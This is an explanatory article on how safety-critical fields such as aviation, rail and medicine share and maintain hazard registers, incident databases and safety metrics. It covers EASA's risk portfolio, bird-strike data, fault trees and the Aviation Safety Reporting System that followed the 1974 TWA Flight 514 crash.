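# How safety-critical fields maintain shared hazard analyses, datasets and metrics over time

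## Why safety analyses and data are shared, and how they go out of date

Airlines, hospitals, manufacturers and their regulators share much of their safety knowledge. They share hazard analyses, which are structured accounts of what could go wrong, how, with what consequences, and what prevents it. They also share datasets of accidents and less serious events, and metrics for comparing years or operators, such as collisions per million flights. Few organisations could build these resources alone, because serious failures are so rare that a single airline or hospital sees only a handful.

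The main examples of sharing come from aviation, medicine and standards bodies. Airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers share flight data, lists of common hazards and incident reports, including those they send to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Hospitals, drug makers and patients share reports of suspected harm from drugs and devices, many of them with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In standards bodies, competing companies and other interested parties agree on technical requirements and methods of analysis, and committees periodically review the resulting documents.

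For example, aviation has a shared dataset, a hazard analysis and a metric for bird strikes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, funds the National Wildlife Strike Database and runs it with the Department of Agriculture. By the end of 2024, the database held 319,047 reports from pilots, mechanics, controllers and airport staff, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). The hazard analysis is the wildlife hazard assessment, in which an airport works out which animals live nearby, what attracts them and what danger they pose to aircraft. Every US airport with a certificate for passenger service has completed one. The metric is the number of damaging strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings.

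Datasets, analyses and metrics help improve one another. Analysts used the reports to compare the 33 bird species that aircraft hit most often in 2024, and found that average body mass closely predicts damage (R² = 0.89). Airports can therefore rank species by how dangerous they are, which makes damaging strikes a better metric than all strikes. This metric also helps show whether controls work. At passenger airports, the rate of damaging strikes below 1,500 feet stayed level from 2000 to 2024, although many large bird species became more numerous. Above 1,500 feet, where an airport's fences and bird-scaring have little effect, the rate rose. The FAA thinks wildlife management at airports probably explains the better result near the ground. The difference between the two altitudes supports that view, but it is not a controlled test.

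### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Geese feeding beside a runway are a hazard even if none ever enters an engine. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so the same geese pose a greater risk when traffic is heavy. An occurrence is any reported safety event, from a minor deviation to an accident. A near miss is an occurrence that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a flock passes just under the wing and the pilot files a report. A repository is a store of safety records that many organisations or people contribute to under common rules.

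Official definitions of a hazard vary. The *Guide to IRM Appendix A Terminology and Benefits of IRM*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft accident or incident. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs occurrence reporting in European civil aviation, also includes anything that could reduce the "ability to perform a prescribed function". A control-tower radio that sometimes cuts out meets the European definition on that ground alone, but under ICAO's definition an analyst would have to argue that the fault could contribute to an incident. This difference hardly matters within one organisation, but it causes trouble when two organisations try to merge their hazard lists.

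A steward is the body responsible for running a shared repository, register or metric and keeping it current. American health care uses the word formally. The eCQI Resource Center's *Measure steward*, a federal glossary entry, defines the steward of a quality measure as its owner, responsible for maintaining it. *Roles in Measure Development*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, adds that the steward approves updates, has the final say on design and testing, and keeps the measure in line with current practice.

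Repositories include near misses because accidents are so rare. The FAA's *Runway Safety Report* (2008) counts 67 runway incursions in the most severe category for fiscal years 2004 to 2007. A runway incursion is an event in which an aircraft, vehicle or person on the ground creates a collision hazard on a runway, and in the most severe category those involved either collided or took extreme action to avoid it. Only one of the 67 was a collision, and it killed nobody, so an analyst who studied only collisions would have had a single case to learn from.

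### Tracing failures forward and backward

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the parts of a system. Analysts list each part, the ways it can fail, and how each failure would affect the whole system, and they often add probabilities.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. Analysts start from one undesired "top event", such as the failure of a main engine, and ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and so on. They join the causes with logic gates, using an OR gate where any one cause is enough and an AND gate where all must happen together. They can then use the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic failures that produce the top event. A cut set with only one member is a single point of failure.

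In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) apply FMEA to two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures the amplifier fails "open" and the other keeps working. In 5% it short-circuits and takes the system down. The last 5% covers 28 rarer failure modes, which the analysts cautiously treat as equally serious. Each amplifier therefore contributes two critical entries of 0.05 × 0.001, and the chance that a single failure brings down the system is 4 × 0.00005 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Assuming that any amplifier failure brings down the system would give 1 in 500.

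A fault tree for the same circuit would add the case where both amplifiers fail open, which the FMEA leaves out. If the two fail independently, the chance is (0.9 × 0.001)², less than one in a million, which is negligible compared with 1 in 5,000. But identical parts can share a manufacturing defect, and then the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

FMEA examines only one fault at a time, and a fault tree covers only one top event and the causes that the analyst judged realistic. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that FMEA and similar methods can turn into form-filling, and that an analyst working alone cannot survey a complex system correctly.

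The rates for rare failures in such an analysis come largely from other people's experience. Engineers can re-evaluate a fault tree as information on defects and near failures arrives, and the handbook describes this as common practice in the nuclear industry. Unless they do, the tree keeps its original probabilities.

### What pooling adds

Suppose a precursor event, which sometimes comes before an accident, happens on average once in 500,000 flights. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would average 100,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.2 of these events a year. If the events are independent and their rate is constant, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the airline's chance of seeing at least one event in a year is 1 − e^−0.2, or about 18%. It has a 14% chance of seeing none in ten years. Pooled data from 10 million flights a year would contain an average of 20 events a year.

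Pooling also makes a change in the rate visible. If the precursor becomes twice as common, the airline should expect 0.4 cases a year and will still see none in about two years out of three. The pool's yearly count rises from around 20 to around 40. Chance alone typically moves a count of 20 by only four or five in either direction, so analysts would notice the increase within a year.

Small operators are the most likely to have too little data of their own. The National Business Aviation Association tells its members that many of them do not generate enough to understand their own risks. It points them to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that the FAA and the industry launched in 2007 to pool flight data and safety reports. More than 45 commercial operators and 150 corporate and business operators take part. A whole country can also have too little data.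 The European Union justified its common repository partly on the ground that isolated national reporting systems are less efficient than a network. Some kinds of accident are rare even in a large country. In American records, collisions with birds, deer and other animals destroyed 88 civil aircraft between 1990 and 2024, about two and a half a year across more than 2,000 airports.

The arithmetic assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, but real events are less evenly spread. In the FAA's figures for 2004 to 2007, airports with control towers had 1,353 runway incursions, an average of one per 183,621 operations (take-offs and landings). Of the 504 airports, 215 had none and two had more than 30. Traffic explains part of the spread, since a quiet airport has few chances for an incursion, but it probably does not explain the two highest counts. At the average rate,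 an airport would need about 1.4 million operations a year to expect more than 30 incursions in four years, and no American airport is that busy. Some airports have confusing taxiway layouts, for instance, and an average over all 504 would be a poor guide to them. Events can also be linked, as when one misleading sign or one bad batch of parts causes several similar incidents. Pooled data are therefore most useful when analysts can still break them down by place, equipment and type of operation.

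### Four ways of going out of date

A shared analysis, dataset or metric goes out of date when the system, its use, the contributors or the definitions change, or when nobody has both the job and the money to update it.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a safety analysis can go out of date when the system changes. The aircraft had an automatic flight-control feature, MCAS, that could push the nose down. A federal inspector general found that Boeing made MCAS more powerful under some conditions during test flights in 2016 but sent the FAA no documents detailing the change, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing fell short in disclosing key changes to Max*. FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but others at the agency whose assessments depended on it did not. Key certification engineers and the staff who approve the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they were unaware of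 it, the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reported. Agency engineers first examined MCAS in detail more than two months after a MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018.

Surroundings also change, usually more slowly. The US population of the anhinga, a large water bird that tends to soar in flocks, has grown from about 25,000 to 65,000 since 1990. An airport that still relied on a wildlife assessment from the 1990s could underestimate the danger these birds pose to aircraft.

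A change in who contributes is harder to spot because it looks like a change in safety. Reports of wildlife strikes rose 14% in 2024, while aircraft movements rose 3 to 4%. Aircraft may have hit more animals, or people may have reported a larger share of strikes; the count alone does not show which. The FAA study *Trends wildlife strike reporting* examined this question for 1990 to 2008, along with whether voluntary reporting was good enough or the agency should make it mandatory. The share of reported strikes that caused damage fell from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2024, which could mean that airports became safer or that people began reporting more harmless strikes. The rate of damaging strikes per aircraft movement is more reliable, if one assumes that people have always been more likely to report damaging strikes than harmless ones.

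Pooled flight data has the same weakness. NBAA says the ASIAS data has so far come only from fixed-wing aircraft, and ASIAS is recruiting helicopter operators. Once they join, the averages that members compare themselves against could shift even if nobody flies differently.

A metric can change suddenly when its definition changes. The FAA originally counted 370 runway incursions in fiscal year 2007, but its *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009) gives an estimated 892 for the same year. In the meantime, the agency had adopted ICAO's definition, which includes any incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway, even with no other aircraft nearby. Comparing the old 370 with the 1,009 incursions of 2008 would suggest that incursions had nearly tripled, but under the new definition they rose 13%. Both counts for 2007 included 24 serious incursions,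 so the whole difference was in the milder categories. The FAA could re-estimate its earlier years because it had already been tracking the milder events as "surface incidents".

In medicine, many quality measures identify patients by diagnosis code, so routine code changes can make the measures outdated. CMS's *Annual Update* makes measure developers responsible for ensuring that the measures are revised when this happens.

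The remaining issue is upkeep. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path and its failure to "regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data". That finding alone does not establish whether the FAA lacked money for the reviews, had never clearly assigned them, or had some other reason for not doing them.

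Some stewards work to a timetable. A US health-care measure endorsed through the CMS process enters a five-year maintenance cycle, and its steward or developer must then submit it for review again. The wildlife strike database has relied more on steady funding and long-serving staff than on a timetable. Sandra Wright managed it from 1995 until she retired in 2015, and the FAA credits her standards of data quality and consistency with making long-term analyses of the data possible.

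## Shared hazard registers

A shared hazard register is a maintained list of hazards that affect many organisations. Each entry includes a risk assessment, the controls in place or in development, an owner and a status. In aviation, an entry is called a safety issue and can cover one hazard or a group of related hazards.

Unlike a hazard register, an incident database records what happened. Suppose wiring behind a cabin panel catches fire on three aircraft in one year. The database gains three records, each with a date, an aircraft and an account of what the crew did. A register has a single entry for fires in places the crew can't reach. That entry stays open, even in a year with no fires, until the steward decides the risk is acceptable.

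The aircraft's manufacturer will also have a risk file, but it covers the wiring and insulation of one product, and competitors seldom see it. If three manufacturers share a weakness, none of their files will show that the others have it too. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires device makers to keep a risk file of this kind.

### The European Safety Risk Portfolio

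The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reissues its register every year as the third volume of the European Plan for Aviation Safety. *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Volume III Safety Risk Portfolio* (2026) lists 199 safety issues, from interference with satellite navigation to balloon pilots who feel pressure to fly in bad weather. Of these, 130 are operational hazards that may lead directly to an accident, such as ice on a wing, or "systemic" issues linked to existing rules. The other 69 are contributing issues, such as a shortage of spare parts, which make another issue worse and which EASA acts on only together with that issue.

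Stakeholders can propose an entry at any time by submitting a form, according to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety*. The agency's analysts also look for candidates. Poralla (2026), in *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting*, lists some of their sources: the EU's central repository of occurrence reports, accident investigators' recommendations, inspection findings, foreign authorities, industry associations and confidential reports from whistleblowers.

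A candidate issue must affect safety at the level of the whole EU system and involve more than one product type, organisation, authority or member state. A cracked bracket on one aircraft model would be too narrow, because EASA can deal with it through an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair a particular product. "Low visibility" is too broad, because it is an environmental condition that nobody can plan to remove. An unstable approach to a runway doesn't qualify either, because analysts use it as an indicator of how operations are going. Poralla adds that a single occurrence should not necessarily create a new issue.

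EASA ranks the accepted issues with a priority index that runs up to 10. The index starts from residual risk, which depends on the worst accident likely to follow and how well existing barriers prevent it. It rises if the issue has already killed people or contributed to a high-energy accident, is new and poorly understood, or affects a large share of flights. Scores from 3 to just under 7 are medium, and scores of 7 or more are high. No issue in the 2026 edition scores high, and interference with satellite navigation comes closest.

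Nine of the top 20 issues are new to the list, but EASA says this is mainly because it changed the method and stopped scoring contributing issues, so a place in the top 20 doesn't prove that a danger has grown. The list also leaves out airports and ground handling because EASA is restructuring that part of the register. Most of the register's entries date from before 2021, when the agency had no clear instructions for writing them. In 2025 the analysts drew up stricter criteria, and an old entry that fails them must be rewritten, returned to candidate status, or removed.

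A technical assessment follows the ranking. EASA's specialists work with experts from national authorities and industry to find where existing barriers are weak and propose actions. One domain, such as air traffic management, leads the assessment, but experts from every affected domain take part. A separate impact assessment then compares the costs and benefits of each proposal. The two assessments together form a document that EASA calls a best intervention strategy. Advisory bodies of member states and industry comment on it, EASA decides, and its management board endorses the result.

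The chosen actions go into the plan's second volume. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Volume II EPAS actions* (2026) lists 129 active ones, of which 69 are rulemaking tasks. Most of the rest are safety promotion, research or tasks for member states. Some are unrelated to the register, because the plan also covers fair competition, efficiency and the environment.

Once the actions are in place, EASA monitors the issue by tracking the rate of related occurrences or, preferably, by trying to measure whether the actions worked. EASA removes an issue when it is no longer relevant, when the agency is redefining it, or when the remaining risk is acceptable without further monitoring.

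In the 2026 edition, the 130 operational and systemic issues stand as follows:

| Status | Issues |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a detailed assessment | 30 |
| Under assessment | 11 |
| Actions being defined | 9 |
| Actions being carried out | 20 |
| Monitored | 60 |

Only 19 of the 60 monitored issues have specific indicators or some other form of active monitoring. For the other 41, monitoring may amount to little more than keeping the entry on the list. The 30 waiting issues suggest that expert time for assessment is scarcer than ideas for new entries.

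The yearly reissue removes old material. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2025* (2025) counted 211 issues. For 2026 the agency added two, removed 12 and amended 39. Those changes would leave 201 issues, but the 2026 edition contains 199. The reissue also doesn't keep every detail current. The third volume lists a rulemaking task on surviving helicopter crashes as ongoing, while the second lists the same task as on hold. For four issues, including pilots lining up with the wrong runway, the only linked action is on hold.

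EASA is now revising the whole plan, and the new version is due to apply from 2027. In November 2025, EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025) extended the existing strategic priorities by a year to allow time for the revision.

### Out-of-specification fuel, from first warning to assessment

One of the two new issues in the 2026 edition concerns synthetic jet fuel. Since January 2025, fuel suppliers at EU airports have had to include a minimum share of sustainable fuel, which starts at 2% and reaches 70% in 2050. Producers make a synthetic component, and a blending facility mixes it with conventional jet fuel. EASA considers the blend safe when it meets the specification, but is concerned that some fuel won't, either because an inexperienced supplier mixed it wrongly or because someone cheated. Cheating is tempting because the synthetic component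 is scarce and expensive, and suppliers have a quota to fill.

Laboratory tests may not detect fraudulent fuel, because the specification directly controls only some of the properties that matter for safety. It controls others only implicitly, relying on normal production to keep them within a familiar range. One of these is the relation between the fuel's density and its electrical permittivity, where a large deviation can cause errors in the fuel quantity shown to the pilots. In *Risks Related to Out of Specification Aviation Fuels*, Karatsivoulis and Rauch ask what would happen if a fraudulent producer aimed only at the required values for the blend and neglected the production process.

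Airlines first suggested the issue of out-of-specification fuels to EASA. A later confidential report described a batch of synthetic component with an unusual distillation curve, which shows how much of a liquid boils off at each temperature. In *Increased Risk of Out-of-Specification Fuels*, Rauch describes the batch as an out-of-specification component that someone had claimed was within specification.

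EASA first responded outside the register. Its February 2025 bulletin, *Risks Related to Out of Specification Aviation Turbine Fuels*, advised suppliers to audit new producers, use independent laboratories and blend the fuel away from airports. The advice was voluntary. EASA did not consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a binding order.

The issue entered the register ten months later, in EASA's *EPAS Volume III 'Safety Risk Portfolios' 2026 Edition* (2025), published on 18 December 2025. It went straight into the top 20, with a technical assessment already under way. Karatsivoulis and Rauch, who lead that assessment, say it is too early for conclusions but report some early lessons: nobody in the supply chain can see all of it, the industry's quality standards are voluntary and some new suppliers question them, and feedback from aircraft operators to fuel producers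 is slow or doesn't exist.

The register does not link the issue to any action, and none of the 15 new actions in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* (2026) deals with fuel quality. The register's links are incomplete and omit, for example, a new rulemaking task on emergency evacuation, but an issue still under assessment would not normally have an action yet.

The other new issue, fire in parts of an aircraft that the crew can't reach, came from accident investigations. It is already a stage further on, with proposed actions under validation, but it has no linked action either. Although the issue is newly listed, a fire of this kind brought down Swissair Flight 111 in 1998, and EASA's requirements for large aeroplanes have included rules on electrical wiring since 2008. Investigators of more recent accidents have called for stricter flammability standards.

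An older entry has reached the action stage. EASA added a separate airworthiness section to the register in 2023 to incorporate the lessons of the 737 MAX crashes. One issue in that section is that a manufacturer can sometimes get a redesigned aircraft approved under outdated requirements, for instance by splitting a significant change into several smaller ones. This issue has one of the three highest scores in the 2026 edition. Two rulemaking tasks now address it, one to amend the rule on changed products and another that could bring cockpit alerting systems on older designs up to a newer standard. Both tasks are new, so there is no evidence yet of their effect on safety.

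### The US Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry

The US Aviation Safety Team manages the American counterpart, the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry. The team grew out of the executive board of ASIAS, the data-pooling programme. Its members include the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, unions, standards bodies and air navigation providers, and it has two co-chairs, one from industry and one from government.

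The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) describes the process. A member of the industry voluntarily submits an issue to the registry in a standard format. The issue can be any potential hazard that affects one or more segments of the industry, or several organisations within one segment. The team then validates the issue and assigns it to a community safety team, a voluntary partnership of government and industry for one part of aviation. Existing community safety teams include the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee and the US Helicopter Safety Team.

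The community team analyses the risk and develops "safety enhancements", such as a change in training or procedures. Operators largely decide for themselves whether to adopt them, since no regulation requires it. The registry stays in use throughout so that the Aviation Safety Team can track which enhancements operators have adopted and whether safety targets are being met.

Outsiders can't follow an issue through these steps as they can in Europe. Under an order the FAA proposed in August 2025, even an issue's title would stay confidential until the team had validated the issue and approved it for release. The FAA argues that companies would otherwise stop submitting issues. But confidentiality also prevents researchers and the public from knowing how many issues are waiting or how long each step takes.

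The notice also does not explain who leads when a hazard belongs to more than one community. The helicopter route near Reagan National Airport was such a hazard because it involved airline flights, military helicopters and air traffic control. EASA's rule for these cases is that one domain leads and the others must contribute. A registry that assigns each issue to a community team needs a similar rule, or an issue can end up with a team that controls only part of the problem.

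### A register with numbers: the Safety Risk Model

Europe's aviation register ranks its issues but doesn't estimate how many people each will injure or kill in a year. RSSB, the safety and standards body of Britain's rail industry, makes such estimates in its Safety Risk Model. The model covers more than a hundred "hazardous events", such as a derailment, a passenger falling from a platform or a worker touching an electrified rail. RSSB estimates how often each event happens on the national network in a year and how much harm it causes on average, then multiplies the two.

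RSSB adds up different kinds of harm using a unit called fatalities and weighted injuries, in which a death counts as 1, a major injury as 0.1, and lesser injuries as much smaller fractions. In an invented example, passengers fall on station stairs 2,000 times a year with an average harm of 0.005, so the risk is 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 units a year. A certain type of train collision happens once in 50 years with an average harm of 20, so its risk is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 units a year. The example shows why the industry needs to estimate both frequency and average harm. An analyst would probably put the collision risk at zero by looking only at last year's records, and would overlook the stair falls by considering only severity.

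For common events, RSSB can take both the frequency and the harm from the rail industry's national incident database. For rare events, analysts estimate the frequency with fault trees and the harm with event trees. An event tree starts from an event like a derailment and branches according to what happens next, such as whether the train overturns, a second train hits it or a fire starts. Each branch has a probability, which analysts estimate using expert judgement where there is little data. Two figures in the model can therefore look equally precise even though one comes from thousands of reports and the other largely from opinion.

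RSSB updates the model in numbered versions to include newer data and reflect changes to the railway, such as different rolling stock. A figure can change between versions because the railway became safer or because the analysts improved the method, much as the counts of runway incursions jumped when the FAA changed its definition. The model's results are national averages, so a train company whose stations have unusually steep stairs has to adjust these figures before using them in its own risk assessment.

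### Hazard lists and logs in medicine

Medicine has no single register that does all of this. It has several partial equivalents, and each lacks something that the aviation registers have.

The closest example in content is a hazard analysis for a generic infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs or fluids to a patient at a set rate. Researchers at the FDA and the University of Pennsylvania developed it around 2009, after years of recalls and injury reports involving many makes of pump. They described a pump with the features that most models share and listed its hazards, such as air in the line, a blocked tube, a drained battery or a nurse entering the wrong dose. They gave possible causes for each hazard and derived safety requirements that any manufacturer could use as a starting point for its own risk file. The analysis was public, which makes it more open than the American aviation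 registry. But it came from a research project, and no steward reassesses the hazards, assigns actions and closes entries each year.

English law requires hazard logs for health software, but they are mostly local. The standard DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts the software into use, such as a hospital. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards with their causes, possible effects on patients, controls and risk ratings. For example, if a records system might show a drug as current after a doctor has stopped it, the manufacturer should log that hazard. The hospital then has to reassess it for its own wards, where staff may use the system in ways the manufacturer didn't expect.

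Both parties must revise the logs when the software or its use changes. Information passes mainly from the manufacturer to its customers. Two hospitals with the same software can each find the same hazard and record it in separate logs, and neither standard creates a national register where anyone would notice the match. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, whose current versions date from 2018. A requirement to pool the logs, or at least the hazards that more than one hospital has found, would bring the logs much closer to a shared register.

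ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that tests medical devices and investigates accidents involving them, publishes an annual list of the top ten health technology hazards. Its engineers, clinicians and analysts propose topics and choose among them by severity, frequency, how widely the hazard could spread, how hard it is to notice, how much publicity it has had and whether hospitals can prevent it. A summary is public, and members get the full report with advice. Because ECRI writes a new list each year, the list stays current but doesn't track earlier hazards. A hazard may drop off because it is under control or because ECRI found something more urgent, and ECRI doesn't give hospitals a status for it.

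### Hazards that have never caused an event

A register that listed hazards only after they had caused an accident would add little to an incident database. But people can imagine hazards without limit, and every speculative entry takes up expert time that is also needed for the 30 European issues already waiting.

A record with no events only limits how high the event rate could be. If an event happens at a constant rate r per flight, the chance of seeing none in n flights is e^−rn, which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After 10 million flights without an event, analysts can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. Three events in the next 10 million flights would still be compatible with the record. The calculation is also valid only if the hazard was present on all those flights, so millions of safe flights on conventional fuel are no evidence about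 badly made synthetic blends.

To decide what belongs in its register, EASA asks whether a condition already exists, even if it has caused no harm. Poralla says an issue should be "non-hypothetical", which excludes a collision with space debris on high-altitude flights that nobody yet operates. The register does include space debris as a danger to ordinary flights. Falling rocket bodies have already led several countries to close airspace, and EASA expects more of them as launches increase. The entry describes disruption and possible risks, such as aircraft waiting beneath the path of the debris, but no collision. The priority index accommodates such issues because novelty raises a score, as past deaths do. The fuel issue reached the top 20 although EASA's description of it cites no accident.

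This boundary seems right, but it leaves a gap for technology that is not yet in use. For the 2026 edition, EASA deleted a general entry on new technologies and automation in air traffic management, reasoning that they are covered by change management, the process by which an organisation examines a change before introducing it. The deletion is partly reasonable, because nobody could assess so broad an entry or say when to close it. But it relies on change management to find the specific hazards and pass them on. That can fail, as it did on the 737 MAX, when some FAA staff were not told about a change Boeing had made to the flight-control software, although their assessments depended on it.

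A register could close most of this gap with a separate watch list for hazards whose conditions don't exist yet. Each hazard would have an owner and a trigger for reassessment, such as the first application to operate high-altitude passenger flights. EASA's pool of candidate issues could serve as this list if each candidate had such a trigger. The American registry accepts any "potential hazard" at submission, so it could accept potential hazards at validation too.

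If a hazard has never caused an accident, the accident rate will probably be zero both before and after a new control, so nobody will learn from it whether the control works. The steward has to measure something earlier in the chain of events leading to an accident. For synthetic fuel, that could be the share of all batches that are tested and the share of tested batches that fail an independent test.

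## Aviation's shared incident reports and flight data

Many entries in a hazard register begin as reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. In the early 1970s, American pilots had no formal way to tell the FAA that an approach procedure was dangerous, and what one airline learned could stay within that airline. That changed because of a crash near Washington in December 1974.

### How Flight 514 led to a reporting system

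On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was about 44 nautical miles from Dulles Airport when a controller cleared it for the approach without giving an altitude. The crew immediately began descending to 1,800 feet, the altitude where the final part of the approach starts. The minimum altitude on that stretch of the route was 3,400 feet. The captain saw this minimum on his chart and discussed it with the crew, but decided the clearance allowed him to go lower. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

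The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, posted online by the FAA (2022), attributes the accident to a misunderstanding between pilot and controller. The captain believed that being cleared for the approach meant he could safely descend all the way. Controllers considered pilots in that position to be navigating for themselves and therefore responsible for avoiding the ground.

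Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. The crew reported it through an anonymous programme that United had started that January. The airline contacted the Dulles control tower and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport and watch the aircraft on radar if they had time. It also reviewed the approach with several of its other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. United therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent a reminder only to its own crews.

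No system existed to pass such a warning to other airlines, which NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) presents as the lesson of the crash. But this is only part of the explanation, because the FAA had already heard about the problem. The Air Force had questioned the procedures in 1967, and TWA itself wrote to the agency in July 1970, calling the situation potentially disastrous. That December, the FAA told controllers to guard against misinterpretation, but it cancelled the notice six months later. At the hearing on the crash, FAA witnesses said they had not known that pilots might misunderstand the phrase.

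A shared repository could have helped by putting these warnings together, though someone at the FAA would still have had to act on them. United saw one crew's error as a slip because its other pilots had read the chart correctly. Alongside TWA's letter and the Air Force's questions, the error would have looked more like the result of a faulty procedure.

Witnesses also testified that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA first responded in May 1975 with a programme that invited them to report to the FAA itself, which could suspend their certificates. In April 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

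The FAA still pays for ASRS, and NASA still runs it. NASA doesn't license pilots or punish them, so it has no use for a reporter's name once the analysis is finished. The FAA may not ask NASA for information that would identify anyone involved, and NASA may not provide it. But only the FAA can offer reporters limited protection from its own penalties, so NASA could not have set up the same system alone. Researchers who studied human error at NASA's Ames centre in California designed the system.

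### What happens to a report

A pilot whose chart shows a holding pattern with left turns when the controller expects right turns, for example, can report the mismatch to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) online, by post or through her airline. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how much further work it needs, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Every analyst has at least ten years' experience in a job such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance (NASA, 2021).

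If the report describes a hazard, the analysts can send an alert without waiting for the remaining steps. They send an alert bulletin for urgent matters and a "For Your Information" notice for less urgent ones. Both leave out the reporter's identity and go to an organisation that can fix the problem, but NASA can't order anyone to act. In 2023 it sent a notice about a chart conflict like the one in this example, and an FAA office confirmed the error and said the charts should be corrected by 5 October. After another notice that year about taxi procedures at Charlotte airport, the airport investigated and found that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions.

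A report's accuracy is investigated only if the report leads to an alert, and most reports never do. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures.

The analysts then look for other reports of the same event. If the co-pilot and the controller also wrote in, the analysts combine the accounts into one record, which may show what each person believed at the time. They matched 28% of reports in 2016, according to NASA (2017).

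NASA keeps basic information on every report, such as the month, place, aircraft type and kind of event. Analysts choose some reports for full coding, describing each event with a fixed taxonomy so that others can search for it. An analyst may also telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. This is possible because reports are confidential rather than anonymous, with the reporter's name and address on a strip at the top of the form. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip as proof that the person reported, then destroys the original report.

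Removing a reporter's name often doesn't conceal who they are. If only one airline flies a certain aircraft to a small airport, naming the aircraft and the airport could identify the crew. The analysts therefore decide case by case what to leave out, and until 1995 they removed the aircraft's make and model from all records. This protects reporters, but researchers can't ask a pilot further questions years later, and without the exact date they would struggle to match the pilot's account to recordings from the flight.

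The finished record goes into a public database, where people have run more than 420,000 searches since 2006. NASA also publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, and answers urgent questions from government agencies within two to ten working days. In 2026 NASA was changing the database's structure and, on its *ASRS Database Online* page, asked people who process downloads automatically how this would affect their work.

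By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, compared with about 400 in its early days. NASA says the reports played a large part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight, but accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

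### Reporting to an airline first

Many reports reach ASRS through an employer. Under an aviation safety action programme (ASAP), airline staff report to their own company, and a review committee decides what to do about each event. The committee normally has members from the airline, the FAA and the employees' union. The airline can also send a copy of the report to ASRS. By September 2010, 59 airlines had 149 of these programmes, according to NASA. Of these, 58 were for pilots, 37 for mechanics and only four for ground crew, so the pool contained much less about loading and fuelling than about flying.

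Controllers have a similar scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, and its introduction shows how much a report count depends on the available channels. In 2006 controllers sent 1,689 reports directly to ASRS, their highest total in a ten-year period. In 2010, with the new scheme running, they filed 8,474 reports through it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Their direct reports to ASRS fell to 56 in 2011. The fall in direct reports and the rise in the combined total probably happened mostly because controllers had an easier way to report, rather than because the number of problems had changed so sharply.

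Airlines also collect information that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. In a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme, an airline regularly downloads data its aircraft have recorded, such as altitude, speed and control positions. Software flags flights that went outside set limits, for instance by descending too fast near the ground. The airline can see how often this happens to its own crews, but not whether other airlines have the same problem.

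### Pooling flight data through ASIAS

ASIAS, the American data-pooling programme, lets airlines make that comparison. Airlines contribute flight recordings and staff reports. The FAA adds radar tracks, controllers' reports and records of aircraft moving on the ground. Analysts can also use weather observations, approach charts and ASRS records.

Each operator signs a memorandum of understanding before taking part. It still owns its data, which neither competitors nor the FAA can look at directly. MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, has held and analysed the data since the beginning. Like NASA in ASRS, it neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. Members agree to use the results only for safety and not to punish anyone, and they see combined figures without company names.

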